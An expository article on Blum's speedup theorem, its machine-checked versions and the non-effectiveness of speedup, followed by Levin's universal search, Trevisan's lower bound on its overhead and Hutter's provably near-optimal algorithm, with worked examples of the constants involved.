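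Young (1973), in *Easy constructions in complexity theory*, had already removed the priority rules that decide which program to deal with first, and had reduced the use of the recursion theorem to a few transparent steps. He adds that some "reasonable" measures don't need even these steps. His proof also extends easily to the operator speedup theorems of Meyer and Fischer. Van Emde Boas still thought Young's proof was more complicated than necessary. He also complained that the recursion theorem obscures the idea, though the main exception was the proof by Hartmanis and Hopcroft.

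The limits need not all come from one function h. Meyer and Fischer showed that a suitable computable sequence of limits gives a function with speedup if each limit is far enough above the next. For memory on Turing machines, they claim that a gap of two exponentials is enough. According to van Emde Boas, Schnorr proved a similar result for all measures and also a kind of converse, that every function with sufficiently large speedup has a computable complexity sequence of this kind.

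### Machine-checked versions

In *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework* (2015), Asperti checked the pseudo-speedup theorem with Matita, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. He notes that Nigel Cutland calls the theorem's proof probably the hardest in his textbook on computability.

Asperti started from Young's proof, in which the limit for program i depends on the actual cost of the version that skips all programs up to and including i. The function is therefore defined in terms of its own cost, and the argument needs the recursion theorem. Asperti observed that an upper bound on the cost is enough. He left the bound open while defining f, estimated the cost of f in terms of the bound, and then chose a bound that satisfied the estimate.

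His bound H(u, n) is for the version that considers only programs from u onwards. Let U(i, n, b) be the cost of running program i on input n with the limit b. In outline, H(u, n) is 1 when n ≤ u, and otherwise

H(u, n) = (n − u)² × U(n, n, r(H(u + 1, n))).

The square is there because the program may have to run up to n − u programs on up to n − u inputs. Each value of H depends only on the value for the next u, so a loop that starts at u = n and works back can calculate H without the recursion theorem.

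It also shows that if r is primitive recursive, then f is too. Functions without a fastest program therefore exist even within this restricted class, which has no universal program of its own.

The version of the theorem that Asperti checked in Matita is more limited than Blum's. He assumed axioms about the resources used by basic operations, such as pairing numbers, adding them and running another program with a limit, and did not show that a concrete machine satisfies them. His speedup holds up to a constant factor, and a program must be able to compute the margin r using resources proportional to its value.

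The step from pseudo-speedup to speedup also caused trouble. Matita's logic is constructive, so a proof that something exists normally has to provide a way to find it. In the standard argument, two functions agree almost everywhere because, after some input, the construction cancels none of the first u programs. No computable bound on that input is available. Asperti therefore used a weaker definition, under which two functions are almost equal if they cannot differ on arbitrarily large inputs. This let him prove pseudo-speedup constructively, but he saw no constructive way to get from there to the full theorem. The usual definition allowed that step, but he could not prove pseudo-speedup with it. He concluded that the whole proof does not appear to be constructive. A proof assistant that allows classical logic would not have this problem.

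No machine-checked proof of the full theorem seems to have followed. Reservoir's *Complexitylib*, a large library for the Lean proof assistant, includes a universal machine and the theorem that more time allows Turing machines to solve more problems, but its list of main results does not include Blum's theorem. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) presents another Lean library, which defines complexity classes through logical formulas and cannot count a program's steps, so it could not express the theorem without a cost model. In August 2026, Salamon and Wehar's *Multitape Alphabet Enlargement and the Linear Speedup Theorem* gave a proof checked in another assistant, Isabelle/HOL, but it proves Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem about constant factors and does not involve cancellation.

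## Why no general procedure finds the faster program

The proof of Blum's theorem speeds up a program i that computes f by storing a long enough table and ignoring the first k = i + 1 programs from then on. It shows only that a suitable table exists. The construction never cancels some of the first k programs, and since nobody can say in advance which ones, nobody can say how long the table must be. Van Emde Boas warns that newcomers often conclude from such a proof that one can carry out the speedup.

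### One missing number

Program i can compute any of the values, however slowly, so the difficulty is knowing when to stop. As mentioned in the previous section, the faster program can store a single number v instead of a table, where v is how many of the first k programs the construction ever cancels. Since v lies between 0 and k, there are only k + 1 possibilities, and we can write down a program for each.

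In the invented run, van Emde Boas's construction cancels programs 2 and 3 on input 5 and program 4 on input 8, and it never cancels program 1. For k = 4 there are five candidates, each storing a different number from 0 to 4. Each candidate follows the original rule until the construction has cancelled at least that many of the first four programs, and then ignores the rest of those four.

| Number stored | Inputs with wrong answers | Stops running program 1 |
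|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 8 | at once |
| 1 | 8 | after input 5 |
| 2 | 8 | after input 5 |
| 3 | none | after input 8 |
| 4 | none | never |

Only the program that stores exactly v is both correct and fast. If the stored number is too small, the program is fast but may be wrong on up to k inputs, one for each cancellation it misses. If the number is too large, the program is correct but keeps waiting for a cancellation that never happens, so it is as slow as the literal procedure.

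We can approach v from below by working through the inputs in order and counting the cancellations among the first k programs. The count never falls, changes at most k times, and eventually equals v, but we have no general way to tell when it has stopped changing.

For any single k, some program prints v, the number of the first k programs that the construction eventually cancels, because any given number is the output of some program. No single program prints v for every k, because such a program would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, write a program, with index i, that ignores its own input, runs p on x and then prints 0. If p halts on x, program i uses nearly the same resources on every input while its limit grows enormously, so the construction eventually cancels it. If p runs forever on x, the construction never cancels program i. Use the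 supposed program to get v for k = i, and run the construction until it has cancelled v of the first i programs. It will cancel no more of them, so p halts on x exactly when program i is among those already cancelled.

For the same reason, no program can compute from k an upper bound on the input where the last of these cancellations occurs. Given such a bound, we could run the construction up to it and count the cancellations.

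The argument shows that no program can carry out this particular recipe for every k. As van Emde Boas points out, this does not yet prove that speedup is non-effective, because some other procedure might find a different fast program for f.

### Running a list of programs in parallel

Call one program r-faster than another if they have costs S and T and r(S) ≤ T almost everywhere. Blum's 1967 paper already contained a result about finding r-faster programs. If r is large enough and f has r-speedup, then no program can produce a list with these two properties:

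1. Every program on the list computes f.
2. Every program that computes f has an r-faster rival on the list.

A list of all the programs for f would have both properties, but no program can produce that list, whatever function f is. By Blum's result, no program can produce a partial list with both properties either.

Suppose that a program L did print such a list. We could then build a new program P that does the following on input n:

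1. Run L for n steps and collect the programs it has printed so far.
2. Run these programs on n in parallel, one step each in turn, together with one program already known to compute f.
3. Print the first answer that any of them gives.

P computes f, because every program it runs computes f, so it doesn't matter which finishes first. L prints each program q on the list after some fixed number of steps, so P runs q on all but finitely many inputs. If q has running time S, P needs at most (n + 1) × S(n) steps for q to finish, because it runs at most n + 1 programs at once, plus the n steps spent on L. (This ignores the steps spent interpreting the programs, which a larger margin would cover.) If S(n) is at least n, the total is at most 3 × S(n)².

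So no program on the list can be much faster than P. But by the second property, the list contains a program that is r-faster than P. With r(m) = 2ᵐ, its running time S would satisfy 2^S ≤ 3S² almost everywhere. This is false whenever S is 8 or more, so L cannot exist.

The argument needs both properties. We can list the k + 1 candidates from the previous subsection for every k, and this list contains an r-faster rival for every program for f. But it also contains programs that give wrong answers, and P would sometimes print one of those.

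Blum took his result to imply that speedup is not effective. According to van Emde Boas, this was a mistake, which Blum admitted in a later paper. To see why it doesn't follow, suppose some procedure did turn every program for f into an r-faster one. Applying it repeatedly, starting from one program, gives an endless list of correct programs, each r-faster than the one before. Running the listed programs in parallel gives a program P that nothing on the list beats by much. But applying the procedure to P gives an r-faster program that is not on the list. There is no contradiction, because the list contains an r-faster program for each of its own members but not for every program for f.

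An endless list of this kind is easy to produce. Let the jth program compute f(n) by the literal procedure after needlessly marking off h(2n − j) cells. Each program is r-faster than the one before it, and the literal procedure alone is faster than all of them.

### Blum's theorem on effective speedup

Blum (1971), in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, gave a correct proof of a stronger theorem:

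*If the computable margin r is large enough, then for every total computable function f there is no program that, given the index of any program for f, halts and outputs the index of an r-faster program for f.*

Because f comes first in this statement, the theorem also covers procedures designed for one particular function, with any finite amount of information about it built in. The procedure may do anything when given an index of another function, and it may succeed on many programs for f, such as those that waste cells. The theorem implies only that it must fail on at least one program for f, by running forever, by producing a program that doesn't compute f, or by producing one that isn't r-faster. This also applies to a program for f that uses such a procedure to speed itself up.

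The margin has to be large because a procedure exists for small speedups. Hartmanis and Stearns obtained them by packing several tape squares into one.

A short proof by self-reference doesn't quite work, because it assumes that the program it constructs computes f. Suppose a procedure σ turned every program for f into an r-faster one. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program e that works out σ(e), runs the resulting program in parallel with a known program for f, and prints the first answer. If e computes f, then σ(e) is r-faster than e. But e finishes soon after σ(e) does, so e is almost as fast, which is a contradiction.

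This proves only that e does not compute f. The program σ(e) may print a wrong answer before the known program prints the right one, and σ need not produce anything useful when its input is not a program for f. Blum used an argument about Turing machines and then converted the result to other measures. Schnorr later proved it directly for all measures, using Smullyan's double recursion theorem, which lets each of two programs refer to its own index and the other's.

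### How large the faster program must be

Blum also gave a positive result in an earlier version of his paper, which he presented at a conference in 1969. A procedure can speed up a program if it has a bound on the size of some program that is faster on all inputs. Size here can mean the program's index, since only finitely many programs have an index below any given number.

One can see how this works by constructing the procedure. Suppose program i computes f, and some program with index at most b computes f and is faster than program i by the margin r on every input. Call it the good program. We don't know which it is, so the new program begins with every index up to b as a candidate. On input n it does two things:

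1. It spends n steps running program i and the candidates on small inputs. It removes any candidate that gives a different answer from program i or is not faster by the margin r.
2. It runs program i and the remaining candidates on n in parallel. If all the candidates finish and agree, it prints their answer. If program i finishes first, it prints the answer of program i.

The new program is always right because the good program is always among the remaining candidates, so if they all agree, their answer is f(n). The new program is also fast on all but finitely many inputs. There are only finitely many candidates, so from some input onwards it has removed every candidate it will ever remove. After that, the remaining candidates all agree and meet the margin, and the overhead of running up to b programs at once is small compared with a large margin.

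For the function f in the previous section, we can compute a bound on the size of a faster program. Given i, we take k = i + 1, write down the k + 1 candidates and use the largest index among them as the bound. This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because the candidate that stores v is inefficient on some initial stretch of inputs of unknown length, so it is not faster on all inputs.

If the good program misses the margin on at most b inputs, the new program can allow for them by removing a candidate only after that candidate has missed the margin more than b times, and the rest of the argument still works. A procedure that always supplied such a b would therefore give effective speedup, which Blum's theorem rules out. This gives a theorem of Schnorr, which van Emde Boas states as follows. For a large enough margin r and any f with r-speedup, no program h can compute, for every index i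 for f, a number h(i) such that some r-faster program for f has an index below h(i) and misses the margin on at most h(i) inputs.

The two ways of storing the missing information already show the trade-off that Schnorr's theorem describes. A program with a complete table is fast on practically all inputs, but no computable function of i bounds its size. Storing only v keeps the program's size bounded, but then no computable function of i bounds the number of inputs on which the program is still slow.

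For some functions, there is no computable bound on the size of a faster program, even one that is allowed to be slow on small inputs. Helm and Young (1971) proved this in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, answering a question of Blum's. For the functions they construct, any much faster program must be larger than the original by an amount that grows more rapidly than any computable function. No procedure can even produce a finite list of candidates that is sure to include a faster program, because the largest index on the list would be a computable bound on that program's size.

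Van Emde Boas gives a more precise version with a very strong speedup. For every program i that computes f, another program can compute f on all inputs up to n + 1 and still beat program i's complexity on n alone by the margin r. But even if we require only a program for f whose complexity on n + 1 is at most that of program i on n, almost everywhere, no computable function of i bounds the size of that program.

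The proof combines the recursion theorem with an intricate diagonalisation, and it needs functions that have operator speedup. Constable and Hartmanis had tried to prove a similar result for ordinary r-speedup, but van Emde Boas thought their proof was incomplete. In 1975 he knew of no answer to the same question for composition speedup, in which the faster program's cost S and the original program's cost T satisfy S(S(n)) ≤ T(n) almost everywhere.

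### Where the faster program starts to win

For the construction that measures memory, the program that stores v is efficient from input m + k onwards, where m is the input on which the construction makes its last cancellation among the first k programs. The program has to follow the original rule as far as m, which may take slightly more than h(m − 1) cells, because that is the limit of program 1 on input m. This fits within h(n − k) cells once n is at least m + k. In the invented run, m is 8 and k is 4, so the program that stores the number 3 is efficient from input 12 onwards.

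The input m can be very large even when the programs involved are short. A program of a few lines can use h(n) cells on every input n up to 10^(10^10) and only a few cells on later inputs. The construction doesn't cancel it until the input passes 10^(10^10), because until then it uses more cells than its limit. A program for f that ignores this program and stores only v is therefore slow on all inputs up to that point, and a program with a complete table needs more than 10^(10^10) entries.

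The objection that a speedup is worthless if it begins only beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ applies to this example. But no general procedure can determine when the objection applies, because no program can compute an upper bound on m from k.

Bridges and Calude (1994) studied the same problem in *On recursive bounds for the exceptional values in speed-up*. The exceptional values are the inputs on which the faster program does not meet the margin. Bridges and Calude proved that one can compute a bound on these inputs from the index of the faster program, but not from the index of the original program. They proved the negative result using the double recursion theorem again.

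The faster program stores v, the number of the first k programs that the construction eventually cancels. If we have this program, we can run the construction until it has cancelled v of them, which gives us m and the bound m + k. With a candidate that stores too large a number, the same calculation would run forever, so the method works only if someone has already found the right candidate.

### Faster programs with finitely many wrong answers

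By contrast, a pseudo-speedup of van Emde Boas's f is easy to find, because we don't need to know v to write the program that ignores the first k programs from the start.

In his 1971 paper Blum proved that a procedure also exists in general. Suppose that r is increasing and large enough, and that every program for f has an r-faster program that agrees with it on all but finitely many inputs. Then a single procedure, given a program for r and any program i for f, outputs such an r-faster program. According to van Emde Boas, the idea is that the new program searches for a more efficient one as it runs, and only finitely many wrong values can appear before the search succeeds.

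Here is one way to organise the search. List all pairs (j, t) of whole numbers, and treat each pair as the conjecture that, on every input beyond t, program j gives the same answer as program i and is faster by the margin r. If a conjecture is false, then some input beyond t is a counterexample, and we can find it by comparing the two programs on one input after another. On input n the new program does the following:

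1. It spends n steps looking for counterexamples, starting with the earliest pairs on the list.
2. It takes the first pair (j, t) for which it has found no counterexample.
3. It runs programs i and j on n in parallel and prints the first answer.

At least one pair is true, since we assumed that program i has a pseudo-speedup. Only finitely many false pairs come before the first true one, and the new program finds a counterexample to each of them after a finite search. From some input onwards it therefore always uses the first true pair, so its answers are correct and it needs only slightly more resources than program j. The search can offset this overhead by looking for a margin somewhat larger than r. The new program always halts, because program i does.

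Before it settles on a true pair, the new program may use a program j that is fast but wrong. The number of wrong answers is finite, but we don't know how many there are or which input gives the last one. If we could compute a bound on the last wrong input, we could run program i on every input up to that bound and store the results in a table. That would give a correct r-faster program, so Blum's theorem implies that no program can compute such a bound from i. We can still check any single answer by running program i on the same input, but that takes all the time the faster program was meant to save.

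## Levin's universal search and its constant factor

For many problems, a program can check whether an answer is right. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given 600-digit number may be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. Leonid Levin used such checks to construct an algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. It runs every program in parallel and prints the first answer that passes the check. Without the check, the first answer could be wrong, because some program prints a wrong answer almost at once.

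Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, considered problems of the form "given x, find a y such that A(x, y) holds". The length of y must be at most polynomial in the length of x, and some program must be able to check A(x, y) in polynomial time. Examples are finding a short proof of a statement and finding a way to match up two networks so that their connections coincide. Levin's Theorem 2 is as follows:

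*Every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term that is polynomial in the length of x.*

Levin's paper is two pages long and contains no proofs. According to the 2011 blog post *Levin's Great Discoveries*, Vladimir Sazonov later worked out a proof of this theorem. Levin recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that Andrei Kolmogorov thought the result too abstract and straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov was more interested in Levin's discovery that all search problems reduce to a few particular ones, a result that Cook and Karp found independently. He supported the paper on condition that Levin include both results.

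### Sharing time among all programs

Levin's universal search runs all programs on x in parallel. In the version that Hutter (2002) describes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, a program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the total time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth of it. When a program halts, the search uses that program's share of the time to check its output. If the output is a solution, the search prints it and stops. Otherwise it drops the program.

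The shares must add up to at most 1. If every string of bits were a program, the total would exceed 1, because the shares of the 2^l strings of length l add up to 1 for every l. Universal search therefore needs a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

If a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, with 0 written for heads and 1 for tails, the sequence begins with a given program p with probability 2^(−l(p)), which is p's share. It cannot begin with two different programs, because no program is the beginning of another. The shares therefore always add up to at most 1.

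Now suppose that p finds a solution for x in S(x) steps and that checking this solution takes C(x) steps. Once the search has run for 2^(l(p)) × (S(x) + C(x)) steps, p has had enough time to produce its solution and have it checked. Either the search has already stopped with another program's solution, or it stops now. Its running time U therefore satisfies

U(x) ≤ 2^(l(p)) × (S(x) + C(x)).

For a fixed p, the factor 2^(l(p)) is a constant. C(x) is polynomial in the length of x, which accounts for the added term in Levin's theorem.

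The bound holds for each input separately. It requires p to solve x, but p may give wrong answers or run forever on every other input. If one program is fastest on some inputs and another is fastest on the rest, the search is within a constant factor of the faster program on each input.

Universal search therefore needs only a correct checker, not a proof that any program is correct. *On Optimal Inverters* (Chen and Flum, 2014) makes this explicit by combining every program with the checker. Each combined program runs the original, prints its output if the checker accepts it, and otherwise runs forever. A program can list all these combinations, and none of them ever prints a wrong answer. But no program can list exactly those programs that solve the problem on every input that has a solution.

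If x has no solution, universal search never stops. We can fix this by also running an exhaustive search through all possible values of y, but on inputs without a solution the combined algorithm takes as long as the exhaustive search. The separate problem of deciding whether a solution exists may have no fastest algorithm.

### Two schedules

A simple schedule, which Hutter takes from Li and Vitányi, numbers the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on and runs them one step at a time in the order

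1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 ...

Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on. Program k gets one step in every 2^k, beginning with step 2^(k−1). If it needs T steps, including the check, the search ends within 2^k × T + 2^(k−1) steps.

For example, program 3 runs on steps 4, 12, 20 and so on. If it needs 100 steps, including the check, the bound is 8 × 100 + 4 = 804 steps. It finishes on step 4 + 99 × 8 = 796, unless another program finds a solution first.

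In this schedule the factor depends on a program's position in the list, which can make it much larger than if it depended on the program's length. If the list contains all strings of bits in order of length, a 100-bit program comes after at least 2^100 − 1 others, so its factor is at least 2^(2^100). Hutter points out that the simple schedule is still at most a constant factor slower than the search with shares of 2^(−l(p)), because that search is itself a program with some number m in the list and gets one step in every 2^m. He recommends using that search directly, because 2^m is large.

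Only some ways of running all programs in parallel give a constant factor. Chen and Flum first prove a weaker form of Levin's theorem with a schedule that works in rounds, where round i runs one more step of each of the first i programs. Program 3 gets one step per round, but the rounds get longer, so its share of the time shrinks towards zero. If it needs a million steps, the search takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps.

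Chen and Flum get Levin's bound by running the programs in rounds that roughly double in length. Round i, starting from i = 0, runs 2^i steps of program 1, 2^(i−1) steps of program 2, and so on down to one step of program i + 1. Program 3 then receives its million steps within the first 22 rounds, which take about 8.4 million steps in total. Chen and Flum credit the idea to Christensen's 1999 master's thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Levin's Optimal Search Theorem and Blum's Speedup Theorem*.

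### How large the constant is

Universal search is very strong by the standards of complexity theory because its constant factor does not depend on the input. The satisfiability problem, for example, asks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. Chen and Flum present a result of Gurevich that P = NP exactly when universal search solves this problem in polynomial time on all formulas that have a solution. So if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for finding these solutions, even if nobody ever proves that it runs in polynomial time.

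In practice, the constant makes the guarantee almost useless. For a 100-bit program, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If such a program finds and checks a solution in a microsecond, the bound for universal search is about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. A hundred bits is less than 13 bytes, and few useful programs are that short. Trevisan (2010) notes in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that universal search may be extremely slow on inputs that a program of about 10 bytes solves quickly.

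The search can finish much sooner than the bound for the fastest program suggests, because a slower program may be shorter. Levin measures this with a quantity he calls Kt, described in his 2021 talk *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*. For a given x, the Kt of a solution is the smallest value of l(p) + log T over all programs p that produce it, where T is the time p takes, including checking the solution, and the logarithm is to base 2. Universal search finds solutions in order of Kt and reaches those with a Kt of up to k in about 2^k steps.

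Suppose that a 100-bit program finds a solution in 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and a 30-bit program finds another in 2⁶⁰ steps. Kt is at most 120 for the first solution and at most 90 for the second. Universal search reaches the second within about 2⁹⁰ steps, although its program is 2⁴⁰ times slower than the first.

Universal search is slower than an exhaustive search through all possible solutions by at most a polynomial factor, because for every solution y there is a program only a little longer than y that stores y and prints it.

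### Why universal search does not contradict Blum's theorem

Universal search is at most a constant factor slower than any other program for the same problem, when the other program's time includes checking its answer. Blum's theorem provides functions for which every program has an exponentially faster alternative. The two results are consistent because Blum's theorem counts only the time needed to compute the answer.

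For factorising, the check makes little difference, because multiplying is much quicker than any known method of finding large factors. For a function f with exponential speedup, it makes all the difference. We can recast f as a search problem: given n, find a y that equals f(n). The obvious check is to run some program q that computes f and compare its answer with y. If q takes T(n) steps and a rival p takes S(n) steps, the bound for universal search is

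2^(l(p)) × (S(n) + T(n)).

This bound is useless, because q alone finds f(n) in T(n) steps. Universal search really is this slow, since it cannot stop until it has checked the right answer, which takes at least T(n) steps. If q takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some input and p takes 1,000, universal search soon gets the right answer from p but then spends 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps checking it.

A program that checks values of f can never be much quicker than every program that computes f. Suppose, for simplicity, that f takes only the values 0 and 1, as in the version of the theorem that Weisstein gives in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*. Let V be any program that checks whether y = f(n), and let C(n) be the number of steps it takes to accept the right value. Then we can compute f(n) in about 2 × C(n) steps by running V on the values 0 and 1 in parallel and printing the one that it accepts.

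Applying Blum's theorem to the program we built from V gives another program that computes f in S(n) steps, where S(n) is at most about log C(n) + 1 almost everywhere. Universal search takes at least C(n) steps if it uses V to check answers. So although a faster checker speeds up universal search, for any checker we choose, some program for f is exponentially faster than universal search with that checker.

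A search problem in Levin's sense must have a check that takes polynomial time. The recast problem has none, because every program for f, and therefore every check, takes longer than any fixed tower of exponentials on large inputs.

If we include the check in the time of every program, exponential speedup is impossible. Suppose a program p takes R(x) steps including the check, and 2^(R(x)) ≤ U(x) almost everywhere. Levin's bound gives U(x) ≤ 2^(l(p)) × R(x), so R(x) ≤ l(p) + log R(x). For a 100-bit program, this fails once R(x) reaches 107, and a checker that reads all of its input takes longer than that on all but finitely many inputs. Levin warns in his talk that leaving out the final check can produce fake speedups if programs can check the relation between x and y faster and faster.

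Hutter's algorithm, the subject of the next section, deals with functions that have no quick check by looking for proofs that programs are correct.

### Whether the constant has to be exponential

The constant for a program is 1 divided by its share of the time, so a program with a thousandth of the time has a constant of 1,000. The proof of the bound works for any shares that add up to at most 1. *Towards Practical Universal Search* (Schaul and Schmidhuber, 2010) describes universal search as asymptotically the fastest method when we know nothing about a problem except a fast way to verify solutions. If we know more, we can lower the constants of programs that seem promising by giving them larger shares.

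At most 1,000 programs can each get a thousandth or more of the search's running time. Similarly, if all 2^100 strings of 100 bits were programs, at least half of them would have a constant factor of 2^99 or more, however we divided the time. Changing the shares therefore lowers the constant factor for some programs and raises it for others.

Trevisan proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can keep the slowdown polynomial in the length of the rival program, even an algorithm that does not divide its time among programs.

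To prove this, suppose such an algorithm exists for satisfiability. Then there are fixed a and b such that whenever a program of length l solves a formula of length n in t steps, the algorithm solves it in at most t × n^a × l^b steps. For any formula that has a solution, there is a program that stores the formula and one of its solutions. The program prints the stored solution when given the stored formula, and searches exhaustively when given any other. The program's length and its running time on the stored formula are both proportional to n.

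The algorithm must therefore solve the formula in at most a constant times n × n^a × n^b steps, which is polynomial in n. Nobody needs to know the program that stores the solution, because the guarantee covers every program. The same reasoning applies to every formula that has a solution, so a formula has none if the algorithm has not finished within this time. We could then decide satisfiability in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP. Conversely, if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability meets the guarantee.

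The proof uses the same trick as the tables of stored answers that prevent any program from being fastest on every input. Trevisan calls the argument very simple and says others may have noticed it before. Oded Goldreich, commenting on the paper, wrote that he had always felt that the overhead of enumerating programs was unavoidable, but had not tried to make this idea precise.

The argument also rules out some slowdowns that are larger than polynomial, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Suppose the slowdown were 2^(√l), apart from polynomial factors. A program that just prints a stored solution for a formula with n variables is only slightly longer than n bits, so the algorithm would solve the formula in roughly 2^(√n) steps. This would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that no algorithm solves satisfiability this fast, even for formulas built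 from clauses of three variables. If the hypothesis is true, the slowdown has to be close to exponential in the rival's length for at least some rivals.

These rivals are artificial, however, because each is fast on only one formula. In 2021 Levin asked about rivals that are faster on infinitely many inputs, which a table of stored answers cannot achieve. He considered search problems to which all others reduce, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that connected points differ, and asked whether such a problem has an algorithm that no rival can beat by a factor of ten on any infinite set of inputs. Universal search does not answer this question, because its constant depends on the rival and can be far more than ten.

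Levin suspects that the constants need not be enormous, though he calls this "just a feeling". People prove theorems and design machines although their brains evolved for other purposes, so he thinks they must have a fairly efficient and universal method of guessing. The main obstacle he notes is that every bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time, so the language would have to be extremely economical.

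## Hutter's algorithm and its restriction to provable programs

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, and many problems have none. If someone claims that the billionth digit of π is 7, the obvious way to check is to calculate the digit. Universal search also cannot decide whether a solution exists, as Hutter notes in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

Hutter's algorithm works for any formally specified function because it looks for a proof that a program computes the function, and once it has the proof, it doesn't need to check the program's answers.

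The algorithm, M, starts from a program p* that computes the function, however slowly, or from a formal specification of it. Given an input x, M is designed to compute p*(x) almost as fast as the fastest program provably equivalent to p*. *The best algorithm ever* (Sheffield, 2023) describes this as finding the best algorithm, proving that it works and then running it. Finding the algorithm and its proof takes constant time because neither depends on the input.

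### Three processes in parallel

M could run all the proven programs side by side, as universal search does, but this would again slow down a program p of l(p) bits by a factor of 2^(l(p)). To avoid this, M spends most of its time on one program at a time, so it has to choose a good one. It therefore also looks for proven time bounds. A time bound for p is itself a program, t_p, which outputs a number t_p(x) such that p halts on x within t_p(x) steps.

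M consists of three processes that run at the same time:

- Process A gets 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all proofs in a chosen formal system in order of length. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p computes the same function as p* and always halts within t_p(x) steps, it adds the pair (p, t_p) to a list.
- Process B gets 10 per cent of the time. It computes t_p(x) for the actual input x, for all pairs on the list in parallel, and remembers the program with the lowest bound so far. Each pair gets a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) of B's time.
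- Process C gets 80 per cent of the time. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each run starts afresh, with whichever program has the lowest bound at that moment. When a program halts, C prints its output and M stops.

Until B has computed its first bound, C runs p* itself.

C cannot get stuck in a slow program, because every run ends after a fixed number of steps. Restarting adds little time, because the runs before a run of k steps take only k − 1 steps in total.

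### The guarantee

Hutter proved that for every program p that is provably equivalent to p* and has a proven time bound t_p,

time(M, x) ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time(t_p, x) + c_p for every input x.

Here time(M, x) is the running time of M on x, and time(t_p, x) is the time to compute the bound t_p(x). The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody needs to know p, its time bound or the proofs in advance.

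Suppose that p* takes 2ⁿ steps on inputs of length n, and that some provably equivalent program takes at most n³. Computing n³ means multiplying numbers with about log n digits, which takes time proportional to (log n)². The second and third terms therefore hardly grow, and on large enough inputs M takes little more than 5n³ steps.

Universal search multiplies the running time of p by an enormous constant, whereas Hutter's algorithm multiplies it by 5 and adds an enormous constant that matters less as inputs grow.

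### Where the factor of 5 comes from

Suppose that the proof for p and t_p is l bits long. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) texts of at most l bits. Checking one of them takes a number of steps proportional to at most l², because for each formula A may have to search the earlier ones for those from which it follows. Since A gets a tenth of the time, it finds the proof by the time

T_A = 10 × 2^(l+1) × (a constant times l²).

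B then has to compute t_p(x) with its own small share of the time. It finishes by the time

T_B = T_A + 10 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)) × time(t_p, x).

From then on, whenever C starts a run, it uses a program whose bound is at most t_p(x). Let k₀ be the length of the run that C is carrying out at time T_B. C has had 80 per cent of the time, so k₀ is at most 0.8 × T_B. There are four cases:

1. C has already finished before T_B. M then takes at most T_B.
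2. C finishes during the run of k₀ steps. All its runs so far take fewer than 2k₀ steps, so M takes at most 2k₀ / 0.8, which is at most 2 × T_B.
3. C finishes during the next run, of 2k₀ steps. All its runs take fewer than 4k₀ steps, so M takes at most 4 × T_B.
4. C finishes in a later run, of k steps. The run before it had k/2 steps, started after T_B and was too short, so k/2 is at most t_p(x). All the runs take fewer than 2k steps, which is at most 4 × t_p(x). Since C gets 80 per cent of the time, M takes at most 4 × t_p(x) / 0.8 = 5 × t_p(x).

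In every case M takes at most 5 × t_p(x) + 4 × T_B, which is the bound in the theorem.

For example, suppose that T_B is small and that p takes exactly 1,024 steps, which is also its time bound. C accepts a result only if the program halts in fewer steps than the run allows, so it rejects the run of 1,024 steps and starts again with 2,048. By the end of that run, C would have used 4,095 steps and M 5,119, or about 5 times 1,024.

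This count is an overestimate, because p halts halfway through the last run. C actually stops after 2,047 + 1,024 = 3,071 steps and M after about 3,839, which is 3.75 times 1,024. The same saving applies in case 4 for any p, so 3.75 can replace 5 in the theorem.

Hutter used a different method, giving C a larger share of the time, to reduce the factor to 4 + ε for any positive ε. This makes d_p and c_p proportional to 1/ε. He wrote that he could not reduce the factor further, but Schmidhuber reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that Hutter told him in 2002 that 1 + ε is possible.

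One schedule that achieves 1 + ε runs only A and B at first. As soon as they have used ε times the lowest bound found so far, M stops them and runs the program with that bound to the end. Take ε = 0.1. If M starts the program after T_B, the program's bound is at most t_p(x), so M takes at most 1.1 × t_p(x) + T_B. If M starts it earlier, the bound is at most ten times the time already used, so M takes at most 11 × T_B.

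### The size of the constants

The proof gives these formulas, where l is again the length of the proof:

d_p = 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p))

c_p = 40 × 2^(l+1) × (a constant times l²)

The factor 40 is the 4 from case 3 times the 10 that comes from giving A and B a tenth of the time each.

For a program p of 100 bits with a time bound of 20 bits, d_p is 40 × 2¹²⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁷. This is larger than the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in universal search, but it multiplies only the time needed to compute the bound. If computing the bound takes 50 steps, this adds about 3 × 10³⁹ steps, which is negligible on an input where p takes 10⁵⁰ steps.

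For a proof of 1,000 bits, c_p is more than 8 × 10³⁰² even without the factor for checking each proof. That is only 125 characters of text, and a formal proof that two programs always agree would normally be far longer. Each additional bit doubles c_p. Schmidhuber considers constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, meaningless in this universe, and quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite."

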